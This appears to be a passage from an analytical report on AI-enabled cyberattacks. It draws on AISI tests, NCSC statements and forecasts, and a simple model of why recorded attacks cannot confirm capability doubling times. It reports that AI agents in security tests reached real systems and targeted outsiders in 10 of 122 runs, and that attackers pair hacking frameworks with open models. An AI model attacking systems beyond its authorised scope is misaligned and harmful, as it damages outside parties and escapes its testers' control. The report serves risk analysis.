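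Some evidence about real networks came by accident. Martin reported in September that when models from Google and other developers reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, they mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. In the incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest tests, agents targeted outsiders in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI discovered this from unusual data transfers and contained it within about an hour of discovery. These cases show that models can get into some real systems, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody chose the targets to be representative or counted every failed attempt.

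### What the NCSC has observed

The NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sees attacks on British organisations. In spring 2026, it expected AI to cause a surge of urgent software updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The surge came, and in early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

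On 22 September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed an increase in attacks comparable to the record patching. On 3 November, he reported that experts still hadn't seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The November statements are compatible because they describe different things. AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply from a low level while exploitation as a whole grows much less than patching. Investigators also need time to connect incidents and recognise that attackers used AI. Martin's report gives no count of attacks, so we can't tell how large a "marked" rise is.

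The attackers used what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", in effect scaffolds built for hacking, which developers intended for authorised security tests. The NCSC said that Artex was attracting the most attention and that attackers combined such frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for further work by people or agents.

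The NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reports that none of the weaknesses was new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability they couldn't already get. The tools' benefits were speed, persistence and low cost. The frameworks were noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future ones might be quieter.

On 1 December, the NCSC responded to Zero Energy in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet government security standards. Defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. The NCSC advised organisations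 to patch internet-facing systems within hours and warned that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

This is a sensible reading of the test. Many real networks are worse protected than Zero Energy, and the test's lack of defenders matters less for them. A small company with no security team, for example, may also have nobody to respond to an alarm.

### Why a rise in attacks can't confirm a doubling time

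AISI tests the best models it can get, with safeguards off, while criminals use what they can obtain and choose the easiest method that pays. If they can break in through an old, unpatched flaw, they have no reason to spend 15 hours on original research. So the NCSC's finding that attackers used only known weaknesses doesn't show the limit of what models can do.

The number of AI-assisted break-ins that investigators record, *I*, depends on at least four things:

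*I* = *U* × *A* × *s* × *r*

*U* is the number of attackers using AI, *A* is the average number of targets each of them attacks, *s* is the share of attacks that succeed, and *r* is the share of successful attacks that investigators notice and attribute to AI. If a free framework doubles the number of these attackers and lets each of them attack three times as many targets, recorded break-ins rise sixfold even if the models don't improve.

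Better models mainly affect *s*, and sometimes only slightly. For example, a model's 50% horizon might double from one hour to two. On the logistic curve from the section on growth rates, with *b* = 1, its chance of completing a task that takes an expert five minutes would rise only from 92% to 96%, because it could already do most such tasks. Its chance of completing a ten-hour task would rise from 9% to 17%. The doubling would therefore increase successful attacks by about 4% if attackers stick to five-minute tasks, and by more than 80% if they attempt ten-hour ones.

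A flat count of recorded attacks wouldn't refute a doubling time either. Attackers may not have access to the best models, and defenders may be patching faster. Attacks might also be getting harder to notice, which would lower *r*. Today's frameworks are noisy, so a switch to quieter ones could lower the count while the danger grew.

The recent rise began shortly after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so attackers may have benefited from a stronger open-weight model. But the spread of Artex could explain the rise just as well, and Martin's report names frameworks but no models. The NCSC would need to publish counts by framework, model and type of weakness to separate the two explanations. A growing share of incidents involving zero-days or long attacks without human help would be much better evidence that the abilities AISI measures have reached attackers.

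### The threat to 2028

The NCSC's forecasts describe what attackers will probably do with AI:

- By 2028, it is "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, and China and Russia will routinely use AI in their cyber operations, as Martin reports from the annual review.
- Also by 2028, attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.
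- AI will probably make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" is defined as a probability of roughly 80–90%. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* omits the phrase and describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

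None of these forecasts extends a doubling time into the future. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its assessment of the threat to 2028, lists classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources as its evidence. AISI's results may well have informed it, but the NCSC has made similar forecasts without them. In May 2025, six months before AISI made its first doubling-time estimate, the NCSC published an assessment of the threat to 2027, which judged that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and more frequent.

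Even if the forecasts came true, they couldn't settle the dispute about growth rates. A single ransomware attack with AI-powered malware would fulfil the first forecast, and that could happen whether horizons double every eight months or every three.

The NCSC's prediction on 1 December relies on the lag between open and closed models in AISI's tests, not on the doubling time. According to KBY Technologies, the agency expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September gives January to March 2027, and counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's in November gives March to May. Open-weight models have lagged further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, so those months may be too early, but the longer lag would still fit a prediction that covers all of 2027.
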